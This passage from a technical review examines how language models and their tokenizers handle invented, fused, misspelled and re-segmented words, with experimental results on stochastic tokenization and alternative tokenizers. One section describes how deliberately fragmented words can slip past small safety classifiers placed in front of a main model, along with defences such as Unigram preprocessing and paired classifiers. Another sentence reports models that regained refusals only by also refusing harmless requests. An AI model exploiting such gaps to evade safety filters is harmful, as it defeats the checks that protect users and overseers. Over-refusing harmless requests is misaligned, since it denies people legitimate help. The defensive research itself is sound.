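The best thresholds for four tokenizers lay between 2.69 and 2.92. The method correctly classified more than 99% of the texts in a test on about 20,000 English prompts and their encoded versions. It needs almost no extra computation, because the system has to tokenize the text anyway.

A single invented word hardly changes such an average. If 19 words of a sentence take one token each and the twentieth takes five, the sentence has 24 / 20 = 1.2 tokens per word, which is unremarkable. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore also apply their threshold to a short window that moves through the text. To find individual words, a system could count the tokens in each word and flag any word with four or more:

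| String | Tokenizer | Tokens | Characters per token | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| movestable | Llama-3 or Mixtral | move, stable | 5.0 | no |
| superbizarre | BERT | superb, izarre | 6.0 | no |
| northeastern | Llama-2 | n, ort, he, astern | 3.0 | yes |
| templatize | BERT | te, mp, lat, ize | 2.5 | yes |
| hawaii | Llama-2 | ha, w, ai, i | 1.5 | yes |

The rule flags an ordinary word, a technical term and a lowercase name. It misses the two strings with the most misleading splits because their tokens are long and familiar, which is why they mislead. A threshold of two tokens would catch both, but it would also flag "patrolling" and a large share of uncommon words.

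False alarms quickly outnumber real finds, because most words in a text are harmless. Suppose that one word in 1,000 is a misleading constructed word, and that a flag catches 90% of these but also 2% of all other words. In a text of 100,000 words, the results would be

- correct flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false alarms: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

Only about 4% of the flagged words would be true positives. That may be acceptable if a flag only makes the system ask what the word means, but not if it blocks the message.

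The threshold fails for some languages. The Tamil name for Tamil, தமிழ், and the Bengali name for Bengali, বাংলা, each have five Unicode characters. A tokenizer that splits them into single characters produces five tokens for each, so the rule above would flag both. According to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Qwen3's tokenizer splits text in both languages almost this finely, while Gemma 3's uses much longer pieces.

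A separate threshold for each language would stop these false alarms, but it couldn't make the flag useful with Qwen3's tokenizer. If a tokenizer already splits ordinary words into single characters, it can't split an invented word any further. Many Armenian sentences have only one valid segmentation with this tokenizer, so the token count is almost useless for judging how unusual a word is.

Zychlinski and Kainan's method was much less reliable on Chinese and Arabic, so they added GPT-2's tokenizer as a cross-check. They decode each GPT-2 token separately, add up the lengths of the decoded pieces and divide by the length of the text. For English, the ratio is 1. GPT-2 splits the three Chinese characters 你好吗 into six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character or placeholder, so the ratio is at least 6 / 3 = 2. The system treats a high ratio as a sign that the text is in another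 script, where short tokens are normal. This removes false alarms, but the system still can't tell whether a Chinese or Tamil text contains an odd word.

Busigin and Pinter's early-layer probe might work better than a token count on individual words, but the system would have to run the model's first layers to use it.

### Comparing two tokenizers

Two tokenizers that split a word in different places may reveal an uncertain boundary that a token count misses. BERT's tokenizer splits "superbizarre" into "superb" and "izarre". With invented but plausible token probabilities, a Unigram tokenizer's calculation could look like this:

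- super + bizarre: 0.0002 × 0.00001 = 2 × 10⁻⁹
- superb + izarre: 0.00002 × 0.0000001 = 2 × 10⁻¹²

Unigram gives the correct split 1,000 times the probability of the wrong one, because "izarre" is rare outside "bizarre". Comparing its split with the one from BERT's tokenizer would flag the word. Tokenizing a text twice takes very little compute.

But tokenizers also differ on harmless words, as BPE and WordPiece do on "nest" with the toy vocabulary. They can even produce the same wrong split. Both possible splits of "movestable" consist of common words, so Unigram may split it into "move" and "stable" for the same reason the space-restoring program did.

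### When a classifier and the model read different text

Many services check each message for spam, abuse or attempts to manipulate the main model by first sending it through a small classifier. This classifier often has its own tokenizer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) converted 100 random token sequences from the classifier model DeBERTa into tokens for Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. The sequences became 1.73 times as long on average, so 20 DeBERTa tokens became about 35. The difference is probably smaller for ordinary text, but the result shows how much the two vocabularies can differ.

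The two models can also differ in how well they combine the pieces of a split word. Unusual tokens generally reduce accuracy more in small models than in large ones, and classifiers are usually small to save time and money. A large model may therefore correctly interpret a badly split word that the classifier in front of it doesn't recognise. A WordPiece tokenizer can even replace the whole word with the "unknown" token, so the classifier never receives it.

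Researchers who tested nine classifiers in June 2025 found that those with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers missed altered words, while those with Unigram tokenizers did not. For the vulnerable classifiers, they propose splitting the text with a Unigram tokenizer first, then translating the pieces into the classifier's own tokens. For "superbizarre", a BERT classifier would receive the tokens for "super" and "bizarre" instead of "superb" and "izarre".

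The classifier needs no retraining, but it receives token sequences that its own tokenizer would not have produced. *Broken Tokens?* found that instruction-tuned models tolerate such sequences well, but small classifiers may not. The layer also inherits Unigram's mistakes. For example, Unigram may split "movestable" wrongly.

Nine classifiers are too few to show that Unigram itself caused the difference. Each model family comes with its own tokenizer, so the classifiers with Unigram may also have differed from the others in design and training data. A better test would be to train the same classifier several times, each with a different tokenizer, as Altıntaş and colleagues did with language models.

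Using a Unigram tokenizer doesn't seem to be enough. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* is built on a model from the DeBERTa-v2 family, which uses Unigram. Yet the model card for the smaller *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* lists a change to tokenization in this generation of classifiers to counter manipulated spaces and fragmented tokens.

A service can also run two classifiers with different tokenizers and treat disagreement as a warning. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* reports that this detects text designed to mislead only one of them. The service has to run a second classifier on every message, and it gets no warning if both make the same mistake.

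## Does training on varied segmentations make models robust?

Preprocessing can do little about words such as "superbizarre", but developers can train the model to handle different cuts. In stochastic tokenization, the training program varies the cuts at random, so "newest" appears sometimes as one token and sometimes as [new, est] or [n, e, w, est]. After training, the tokenizer still cuts users' text into its canonical tokens. Ordinary instruction tuning already makes models tolerate many unusual cuts, a tolerance that Jain and colleagues call substantial but incomplete. Stochastic tokenization therefore only has to help with the cuts that models still handle poorly.

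### Drawing a segmentation at random

Kudo introduced the idea in 2018 for translation models and called it subword regularization. The hope was that a model that meets "books" both whole and as "book" plus "s" would learn how words are built. Each time the training program uses a sentence, it draws one segmentation x with the help of Unigram's probabilities:

chance of drawing x = P(x)^α / Σ P(x′)^α

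The sum runs over all candidate segmentations x′, and a smaller α makes the draw more even. In the earlier example, Unigram gave [n, est] a score of 0.0012 and [ne, s, t] a score of 0.000036. If these were the only candidates, the program would draw [n, est] 97% of the time with α = 1 but only 67% of the time with α = 0.2. Kudo used values between 0.1 and 0.5. Translations improved most when there was little training text or when the test text came from a different field than the training text.

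Kudo's method needs Unigram, whereas most language models use BPE. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, found a way to get varied segmentations from BPE itself. Their procedure skips merges at random:

1. List every merge that the rules allow in the current row of pieces.
2. Remove each merge from the list with probability p.
3. Apply the highest-ranking merge still on the list and return to step 1, where the removed merges get a new chance.
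4. Stop when the list is empty.

With p = 0 this is ordinary BPE, and with p = 1 it returns single characters. Provilkov and colleagues usually trained with p = 0.1. The toy tokenizer needs two merges to build "low", first l+o and then lo+w, so at this rate the chances are

- [low]: 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%
- [l, o, w]: 10%
- [lo, w]: 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%

Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024), in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, repeatedly sampled segmentations of "tokenization", also with p = 0.1. In 97.77% of the samples, the word kept its three canonical tokens, [to, ken, ization]. Another 1.89% split "ken" into "ke" and "n", and 0.25% split it into "k" and "en". Other segmentations made up the remaining 0.09%.

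The first figure looks too high, since the last merge alone should fail in 10% of the samples. The software may have applied dropout differently. Either way, a single alternative makes up 85% of the non-canonical samples.

Cognetta and colleagues suspected that this imbalance wastes part of the benefit. They gave each word a fixed chance of receiving a randomly chosen segmentation, with all possible ones equally likely. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. From English to German, the score was 28.4 with ordinary BPE, 29.4 with dropout and 30.2 with their method. From English to Romanian, the scores were 23.6, 24.0 and 24.1. Cognetta and colleagues didn't test whether these small differences are statistically significant.

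The benefit also shrinks as the training data grows. When Provilkov and colleagues translated from English to French, dropout added 1.5 points with 250,000 sentence pairs but only 0.5 with 16 million. With the larger set, dropout helped only when applied to the English text alone, and applying it to both languages lowered the score by 0.7 points. Language models train on far more text, so these results alone don't show that dropout would improve them on ordinary text.

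### Splitting finished tokens

BPE-dropout needs the tokenizer's merge rules, and it can produce pieces that an existing model has no token for. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, avoid both problems by starting from finished tokens:

1. Tokenize the text normally.
2. Pick one token at random.
3. Replace it with a randomly chosen pair of vocabulary tokens that spell the same string. If there is no such pair, leave it alone.
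4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of attempts reaches a set share of the original number of tokens, by default 10%.

Because StochasTok keeps the vocabulary the same, a developer can use it for only part of training. Sims and colleagues trained a model with 50 million parameters normally for 30,000 steps and then with StochasTok for 2,000. It could then learn to answer questions about the letters in words almost perfectly, while a model that received 2,000 more normal steps could not. In another test, they gave models "The chef sighed and put the" in six tokenizations. The StochasTok model continued with "dish on the table" in five cases, and the normally trained model did so in one.

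StochasTok produces some segmentations more often than others because it chooses a token before choosing how to split that token. Suppose a word has been split into two tokens, A and B, and the vocabulary allows one way to split A but four ways to split B. The next attempt at a split picks A or B with equal probability. The only split of A has a 50% chance and each split of B has a 12.5% chance, whereas a uniform choice among the five splits would give each a 20% chance.

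The order of the splits has a similar effect. After three attempts on "newest" with the toy vocabulary, [ne, w, es, t] has a probability of 1/3, while [n, e, w, est] and [new, e, s, t] each have a probability of 1/6. The program can reach [ne, w, es, t] by splitting "new" either before or after "est", but it can reach each of the others in only one order.

StochasTok cannot produce some segmentations. Steger and colleagues give the example of "revolution" as [re, vol, ution], which StochasTok could reach only through "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. The method also keeps every canonical boundary, so it might turn [move, stable] into [move, s, table] but never into [moves, table].

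Steger and colleagues developed two alternatives to StochasTok. StochasTok-Uni chooses the number of splits for each canonical token as StochasTok does, then samples uniformly from all segmentations of that token with that many splits, including ones like [re, vol, ution]. Uniform-K samples uniformly from all segmentations of the whole text that differ from the canonical one by a given number of new tokens. It can move boundaries, so it can produce [moves, table].

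### Varying the tokens at different stages of training

Steger and colleagues varied the segmentations in pre-training, in fine-tuning and in the examples within a prompt. Most of their tests use a quiz by Sims and colleagues, with questions such as which of four words has the most b's or which ends with "o".

Pre-training with StochasTok helped the 50-million-parameter model learn the quiz, but made it only mildly more robust to other segmentations. When the model was fine-tuned on the quiz with canonical tokens alone, its accuracy still fell as the test questions were split into more pieces. Its accuracy was much more stable when the segmentations also varied during fine-tuning.

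Fine-tuning also worked without special pre-training. Steger and colleagues took a publicly available Llama model with one billion parameters and trained a small set of extra weights on the quiz. They compared the model's accuracy on canonical tokens and on segmentations drawn uniformly at random from all possible ones. The second column gives the average number of splits per token during fine-tuning.

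| Segmentations in fine-tuning | Splits per token | Accuracy, canonical tokens (%) | Change with random cuts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8 | −8.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.5 | 93.6 | −0.1 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2 | −0.6 |

One split for every ten tokens removed more than half of the loss, and Uniform-K removed most of it at that rate. With one split for every two tokens, the loss almost disappeared and the three methods performed equally well. The test has 500 questions, so one percentage point is five questions, and the small differences in the lower rows mean little.

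### Random and worst-case cuts

The methods differ more in the worst-case test mentioned earlier, which uses the segmentation that most lowers the score of the right answer. The Llama model reached 69.6% on this test after Uniform-K training, compared with 6.1% after canonical fine-tuning. Random cuts no longer hurt the Uniform-K model, but it still lost more than a quarter of its correct answers in the worst-case test. The true worst-case result may be even lower, since no test can try every segmentation of a question.

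The small model shows how pre-training and fine-tuning add up. These are its results on a version of CUTE, the benchmark about manipulating words and letters:

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical tokens (%) | Accuracy, worst case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Canonical | 62 | 7 |
| StochasTok | Canonical | 79 | 21 |
| Canonical | Uniform-K | 74 | 43 |
| StochasTok | Uniform-K | 86 | 71 |

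Part of the improvement in the last column comes from the models' higher overall accuracy. But in the worst case, the model trained on canonical segmentations lost almost nine-tenths of its accuracy, while the model trained on varied segmentations at both stages lost less than a fifth.

Steger and colleagues also corrected StochasTok's two faults separately to see which matters more. Adding the missing segmentations made the Llama model more robust in the harder versions of the worst-case test. Sampling more evenly from the existing segmentations brought no significant improvement. Training on many different segmentations therefore seems to help, even if some of them appear rarely.

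### Varied examples in the prompt

The third approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. Steger and colleagues put ten solved examples before each question and varied how these examples were split into tokens. The table shows the percent accuracy of a Llama model with eight billion parameters. "Varied examples" means that the segmentations were drawn uniformly from all possible ones.

| Test | Canonical examples: canonical question | Canonical examples: re-cut question | Varied examples: canonical question | Varied examples: re-cut question |
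|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter quiz | 83.9 | 70.3 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 78.1 | 71.3 | 77.6 | 75.2 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52.4 | 45.1 | 51.4 | 49.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.3 | 63.0 | 62.3 | 63.8 |

Ten examples reduced the loss on the quiz from 13.6 points to 3.3. On CommonsenseQA, however, the gap narrowed mainly because the model got worse at ordinary questions, and its accuracy on re-cut ones barely rose. Milder variation avoided most of this damage but also protected less. In the worst-case test on the quiz, accuracy was 18.8% after five canonical examples and 45.4% to 51.0% after five varied ones, depending on the method. Users of a text-only service can't use this approach.

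### What the training costs

A model trained this way needs no extra compute to run, because the tokenizer still splits users' text into its canonical tokens. Training takes longer, because splitting words into smaller pieces produces more tokens. In Provilkov and colleagues' experiments, BPE-dropout at p = 0.1 made sentences about 1.25 times as long. Their German–English model needed 525,000 training batches instead of 447,000, and their English–Arabic model needed about twice as many as it did without dropout.

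The dropout rate is also hard to set. Steger and colleagues tried several rates on one sentence with Llama 3's tokenizer. The average number of extra splits was 0.75 at a rate of 0.1 and 3 at 0.25, but more than 22 at 0.5. With the other three methods, the developer chooses the number of extra splits directly. BPE-dropout still protected models better than canonical fine-tuning did.

Heavy variation in pre-training can reduce a model's ordinary ability. Steger and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e to the power of the model's average surprisal per token, so lower is better. The columns show test text with different numbers of added splits per token:

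| Pre-training of the small model | Canonical text | 0.1 splits | 0.5 splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 29.8 | 98.1 | 474.7 |
| StochasTok, 0.5 splits per token | 53.1 | 43.9 | 30.3 |

Some of the increase from 29.8 to 53.1 occurs because the model learned to divide its probability among several segmentations of the same word, which leaves less for the canonical one. But accuracy on four general tests in canonical tokens also fell, by 1.8 to 5 points. Sims and colleagues found no such loss with the same kind of model, probably because they made far fewer splits.

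In fine-tuning, a developer can vary only how the question is split into tokens and keep the answer's tokens canonical, so the model doesn't have to learn to write unusual tokens. The Llama model's accuracy on quiz questions with canonical tokens stayed about the same, but Steger and colleagues didn't report whether its general knowledge or writing suffered.

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026) found that fine-tuning on fragmented prompts restored refusals in three of five model families, but only by making the models refuse harmless requests too.

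### English training and other languages

The quiz is about letters, so it is an especially favourable case for such training. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* provides a test on general knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English school science questions and tested it on translations of similar questions into other languages. They gave the model each training question up to 30 times, either in canonical tokens every time or in a mixture of canonical tokens, single characters and other cuts. The most systematic mixture took its cuts from eight levels of fineness. These are the average accuracies across all languages tested:

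| Fine-tuning | Canonical tokens (%) | Random cuts (%) | Single characters (%) | Relative loss with random cuts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3 | 71.8 | 66.0 | 8.5 |
| Canonical, once | 79.2 | 72.3 | 66.3 | 9.0 |
| Canonical, 30 times | 81.2 | 73.7 | 67.9 | 9.4 |
| Random mixture, 30 times | 81.2 | 74.0 | 68.2 | 9.0 |
| Systematic mixture, 30 times | 81.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 8.6 |

Training on English alone thus improved accuracy in other languages, with both normal and unusual tokens. The researchers call the method an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenization, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The systematic mixture raised accuracy under random cuts by 3.0 points, of which repeating the questions in canonical tokens accounts for 1.9. The relative loss was 8.6%, compared with 8.5% before any fine-tuning, so the model became better at the science questions but remained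 just as sensitive to the cuts.

Several differences could explain why Steger and colleagues got much larger gains. Their training set was about nine times as large. Their canonically fine-tuned model had a loss of nearly 30 points to recover, while Qwen3-8B, which had already been instruction-tuned, started with a loss of only 6.5 points. Remembering how words are spelled may also be easier to practise than understanding fragmented text in 27 languages. No experiment has separated these explanations.

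### Respelled words

Training on different segmentations of "newest" could also help a model handle a misspelling. The toy tokenizer splits "newesst" into [new, es, s, t]. In ordinary training, "newest" appears only as a single token, so nothing connects these pieces with the word. Varied training also includes the split [new, es, t], which differs from that of the misspelling by one token.

Provilkov and colleagues tested this on translation. They changed one letter in about 10% of the words in the source text by deleting, inserting or replacing it. Neither model had practised on such misspellings. The table shows how many BLEU points each model lost:

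| Translation | Loss with ordinary BPE | Loss with BPE-dropout |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| German to English | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| English to French, 4 million sentence pairs | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| English to French, 16 million sentence pairs | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Dropout reduced the damage by 28% to 44%, even with the largest training set, where it hardly improved translations of clean text. Provilkov and colleagues also found a likely reason. With ordinary BPE, common letter sequences rarely appear as separate tokens, so the model learns little about them. Dropout makes them appear separately more often, and tokens with similar spellings end up with more similar vectors.

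This is good evidence for the translation models of 2019, but the results for language models are mixed. Steger and colleagues ran their small model on the benchmark by Altıntaş and colleagues, which contains many kinds of altered text. With canonical tokens, pre-training on varied segmentations lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. The individual categories moved in both directions:

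| Kind of text | Canonical pre-training (%) | StochasTok pre-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelled-out text | 26.7 | 46.7 |
| Historical spelling | 35.0 | 50.0 |
| Errors from neighbouring keys | 29.3 | 41.5 |
| Contractions | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| Abbreviations | 37.8 | 27.0 |
| Web search queries | 35.1 | 24.3 |

The improvements in historical spelling and typing errors fit the idea that the training carries over to respelled words. But judging from the percentages, each category seems to have only about 15 to 40 questions, so the 20-point gain for spelled-out text could come from three answers. A model with 50 million parameters also gets most of the questions wrong however it is trained.

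In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) built benchmarks with typos in general questions, mathematics and programming, and trained the much larger Mistral-7B with BPE-dropout. A dropout rate of 0.2 often improved its answers about letters and shared parts of words, while rates of 0.6 and 0.8 mostly made them worse, perhaps because the training was too short for so much variation. But they didn't run the newly trained model on their typo benchmarks, which would have been a better test. Sims and colleagues also left spelling mistakes to future work.

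### Invented and fused words

No published study tests whether this kind of training helps a language model interpret invented words such as "superbizarre" or fused strings such as "movestable", but there are reasons to expect some benefit. Training on "bizarre" split as [b, izarre] can teach a model that "izarre" is the end of that word, and training on "superb" split as [super, b] can teach it that the token "superb" contains "super". Together, these associations could help it recover the intended reading from [superb, izarre].

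The task is still harder than the ones in these experiments. When training splits "newest" differently, the pieces always join to form the same familiar word, so the model learns to put them back together. That isn't enough for [move, stable], where the s of "stable" belongs to "move". StochasTok gives the model no direct practice at this regrouping because it never moves a canonical boundary. Uniform-K and BPE-dropout can move boundaries, but only in text made of real words with normal spaces. The model would have to apply what it learned there to a string in which "stable" is a real word and only the rest of the sentence shows that it is the wrong one.

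## Would a different tokenizer remove the problem?

A model trained on varied segmentations still receives [move, stable] for "movestable", because its tokenizer hasn't changed. A different tokenizer might avoid the bad cut. Comparing released models can't show whether this helps, since they also differ in size, training data and length of training. Altıntaş and colleagues tested 20 released models on altered text. A small version of Meta's XGLM, which has a Unigram tokenizer, had the smallest relative loss of accuracy, 9%. But this model answered only half of the unaltered questions correctly, so it had little accuracy to lose.

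### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

For TokSuite, Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models, each with about one billion parameters, not counting its embedding tables. All 14 started from the same random values, including identical embedding vectors for any tokens their vocabularies shared, and were trained on the same documents in the same order. The training text was 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

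The test has 4,941 items, most of them variants of 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers translated these into the other four languages and altered them in ways that real users might. They added typos, old spellings and optional accents, removed spaces, and typed Chinese in Latin letters. Mathematical and scientific questions were part of the test too. More than 70% of the models had to answer an original question correctly for it to qualify. The measure is

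loss = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

The table names each model after the source of its tokenizer:

| Tokenizer | Method | Vocabulary | Text read in training (GB) | Accuracy on original questions (%) | Average loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | its own | 32,000 | 216 | 76 | 17 |
| ByT5 | single bytes | 259 | 100 | 80 | 22 |
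| Comma | BPE | 64,000 | 279 | 84 | 22 |
| BLOOM | BPE | 250,680 | 438 | 83 | 22 |
| XGLM | Unigram | 256,008 | 477 | 86 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | BPE | 200,000 | 467 | 85 | 24 |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | 446 | 83 | 24 |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 50,257 | 264 | 84 | 25 |
| Phi-3 | BPE | 32,064 | 287 | 86 | 25 |
| Gemma-2 | Unigram or BPE | 256,128 | 471 | 86 | 26 |
| Qwen-3 | BPE | 151,646 | 411 | 88 | 26 |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | 128,256 | 452 | 87 | 26 |
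| Aya | BPE | 255,029 | 468 | 84 | 26 |
| Tekken | BPE | 130,000 | 437 | 85 | 27 |

TokenMonster lost the least, although its vocabulary is small and comes from English text alone. Its algorithm looks ahead before splitting the text. TokenMonster also uses the same token for "hello" with or without a space in front, while many tokenizers use two. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency makes it robust, but they haven't tested that explanation.

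The losses vary much more between kinds of alteration than between tokenizers. These are some of them, in percent:

| Alteration | Average of all 14 | TokenMonster | ByT5 | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin letters or wrong keyboard, other languages | 31 | 23 | 30 | 34 |
| Optional accents, other languages | 44 | 33 | 44 | 49 |
| Spelling and grammar errors, English | 11 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Contractions, compounds and inflections, English | 24 | 23 | 27 | 25 |
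| Typos, scanning errors and missing spaces, English | 15 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| The same, other languages | 21 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Scientific diagrams and notation | 28 | 10 | 29 | 29 |
| Decorative characters | 53 | 51 | 53 | 11 |

ByT5 treats every byte as a token, and it handled English spelling and grammar errors best. A wrong letter changes only one or two of its tokens, while a subword tokenizer may split the whole word differently. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that changing one character disturbs a subword token sequence far more than leaving out a whole word does.

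That advantage didn't extend to missing spaces. ByT5 lost 18% on English text with spaces removed, compared with an average of 17%. With only about 28 English items per type of alteration, that difference is too small to be meaningful, but the result gives no sign that reading bytes solves the problem of fused strings. A byte-level model never receives "stable" as a single token, but it still has to work out where "moves" ends.

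### How much of the difference comes from the tokenizer?

TokenMonster and ByT5 also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions. Multiplying the averages gives a rough idea of how many altered questions each model got right:

- TokenMonster: 76% × (1 − 0.17) = 63%
- ByT5: 80% × (1 − 0.22) = 62%
- Llama-3.2: 87% × (1 − 0.26) = 64%

The tokenizer with the smallest loss doesn't seem to give more correct answers on altered text. The estimate is rough because the two averages weight languages and subjects differently.

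Chance also affects the ranking. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama-3.2 model from three random starting points and got average losses of 24%, 26% and 27%. All the tokenizers except TokenMonster fall between 22% and 27%, so most of their ranking is unreliable.

The training budget also limits the comparison. Every model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, but a ByT5 token is a single byte and an XGLM token is often a whole word, so ByT5 was trained on 100 GB of text and XGLM on 477 GB. Using the same text for all models would create the opposite imbalance, since ByT5 would need about 4.5 times as many training steps as Llama-3.2 to cover the same text.

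Altıntaş and colleagues also compared four of the tokenizers using equal amounts of text instead of equal numbers of tokens, and concluded that the budget doesn't explain the differences in robustness. The losses were 23% for Llama-3.2, 24% for Gemma-2 and Comma, and 25% for Qwen-3. But Comma's four-point lead over the other three under the equal-token budget disappeared. The experiment also left out ByT5 and TokenMonster, whose models had trained on the least text, so nobody knows how they would do with as much text as the others.

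The researchers also say that all 14 models reached a similar error per byte, which suggests to them that the models are about equally well trained. Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis of 49 models, including those of TokSuite, gives a reason to doubt this. They split the error on a multiple-choice answer into two parts. One depends on how much probability the model gives to the listed options as a group, and the other on how it divides that probability among them. Changing the tokenizer mostly changed the first part, but accuracy depends only on the second. Two models can therefore have the same error per byte and differ in ability.

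Altıntaş and colleagues call tokenizer design the dominant factor in robustness. Their main evidence is that models with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer lost 26% at both 300 million and one billion parameters, and 22% at seven billion. The results for released models are evidence against this. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B, which had far more training text, each lost 17%, compared with 26% for the TokSuite models with the same tokenizers. That difference is about as large as the gap between the best and worst tokenizers in TokSuite. The released models are also somewhat larger, so the improvement can't be attributed to training data alone. Even within TokSuite, larger models clearly handled English typos and similar noise better, with the loss falling from 20% to 15% to 9% as size increased.

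Tao and colleagues likewise found that training can outweigh other differences between models. Noise initially affected eight text encoders very differently. After brief contrastive training, which teaches a model to give related texts similar vectors, noise degraded their performance along nearly the same curve.

### Is Unigram more robust than BPE?

TokSuite gives little support to Unigram's reputation for robustness, which comes partly from classifier tests that used it as a preprocessing step. XGLM's average loss of 22% is lower than that of most BPE tokenizers because XGLM converts decorative characters to plain letters before Unigram splits the text. Without the decorative-character category, its average loss is 23%, the same as for Llama-3.2 and Qwen-3. A BPE tokenizer could use the same normalization.

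XGLM is also the only model in the set that certainly uses a Unigram tokenizer. The paper that introduced Gemma-2 describes the model's tokenizer as Unigram, but the published software implements BPE.

Unigram splits some words better. Most of the tokenizers split the old spellings "capitall" and "Japane" into [capit, all] and [Jap, ane], but XGLM's Unigram tokenizer keeps the modern words whole, giving [capital, l] and [Japan, e]. XGLM still lost 18% on historical spelling, close to the average of 20%. mBERT, whose WordPiece tokenizer splits both words in the same places as XGLM's, lost 11%.

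Besides flattening superscripts, XGLM's normalization shrinks any run of spaces to a single space, so the model can't reproduce the layout of program code. These losses come from the normalization, which a developer could leave out. With Unigram, XGLM averages 1.56 tokens per word over the five languages, compared with 1.78 for Llama-3.2.

Converting an existing model is harder because its embedding vectors belong to the old tokens. A developer would have to create vectors for the new tokens and train the model further.

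### Tokenizers that respect the parts of words

Neither BPE nor Unigram uses information about where a prefix ends. DelBERT showed that cutting at prefix boundaries helps with rare English words, but it needed a separate program to find the boundaries. *SuTRA* (Rathore, Gole and colleagues, 2026) built this information into the merge rules for Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. For example, the Hindi word *asādhāran* ("extraordinary") consists of *a-* ("not") and *sādhāran* ("ordinary"). BPE cuts it into [asā, dhāran], while SuTRA cuts it into [a, sādhāran].

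SuTRA first groups each consonant with its vowel sign, so that no cut can separate them. It then learns merges as BPE does, but with a penalty for crossing a boundary between word parts:

score = f × (1 − c/f)^γ

Here f is how often a pair occurs, and c is the number of occurrences in which joining it would cross such a boundary. The exponent γ falls from 4 to 0 during training. Suppose a pair occurs 1,200 times and crosses a boundary in a fifth of those cases. At the start, its score is 1,200 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 492, so a pair that occurs 1,000 times and never crosses a boundary is merged first. At the end, there is no penalty and the score is 1,200. SuTRA therefore protects the short pieces it learns early, but a frequent token that crosses a boundary can still enter the vocabulary late in training.

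To test robustness, Rathore and colleagues altered 10,000 words per language by introducing letter errors and changing endings. They measured overlap, which is the number of tokens the two versions of a word share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. With the toy tokenizer, [newest] and the misspelled [new, es, s, t] have an overlap of 0. A second score measures how much the alteration changed the tokens of the word's root, so lower is better.

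| Tokenizer | Overlap: Hindi | Overlap: Marathi | Overlap: Gujarati | Root damage: Hindi | Root damage: Marathi | Root damage: Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuTRA | 0.875 | 0.885 | 0.788 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| MorphTok | 0.801 | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.067 | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| BPE | 0.386 | 0.305 | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.324 | 0.296 |
| Unigram | 0.363 | 0.294 | 0.320 | 0.232 | 0.340 | 0.308 |

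Unigram did no better than BPE here either. SuTRA's lead over both is very large, but part of it may come from cutting words more finely. If a word has many short tokens, a typo changes a smaller share of them. MorphTok, an earlier tokenizer of this type, has high overlap scores even though its cuts matched the real boundaries less well than BPE's in all three languages. Finer cuts can't fully explain SuTRA's lead, because it produces far fewer tokens than MorphTok and still scores higher in Hindi and Marathi.

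SuTRA's cuts matched the real boundaries between word parts better than BPE's in Hindi (an F1 of 0.586 against 0.482) and Marathi (0.617 against 0.470), and slightly worse in Gujarati (0.584 against 0.591). The comparison gives SuTRA an advantage because Rathore and colleagues used the same dictionary of word parts to build the tokenizer and to score the cuts.

All of these scores measure the tokens, not whether a model answers more questions correctly. The nearest evidence is a test with small translation models on unaltered text, in which SuTRA beat BPE by 2.3 points from Marathi to Hindi and by 5.3 from Hindi to Marathi, where WordPiece did slightly better still. Better token boundaries don't guarantee better models. Meister cites one study in which the match between tokens and word parts did not consistently predict performance, and another in which keeping roots intact improved word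 representations.

SuTRA produces between 10% and 43% more tokens than BPE, depending on the language. It also needs a dictionary, which has about 560,000 entries for these three languages. Rathore and colleagues built the dictionary with a segmentation program and had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correct the result, so any remaining errors can pass into the merge rules. They tested only a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, much smaller than those of most recent models. As with Unigram, an existing model would need new embedding vectors and more training to switch to SuTRA.

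After training, SuTRA applies its merges without using the dictionary. An English version might well split "superbizarre" correctly, but only if the learned merges happen to produce that split. "Movestable" would remain difficult, because [move, stable] and [moves, table] both split it at valid boundaries between English word parts.

### Models that learn where to cut

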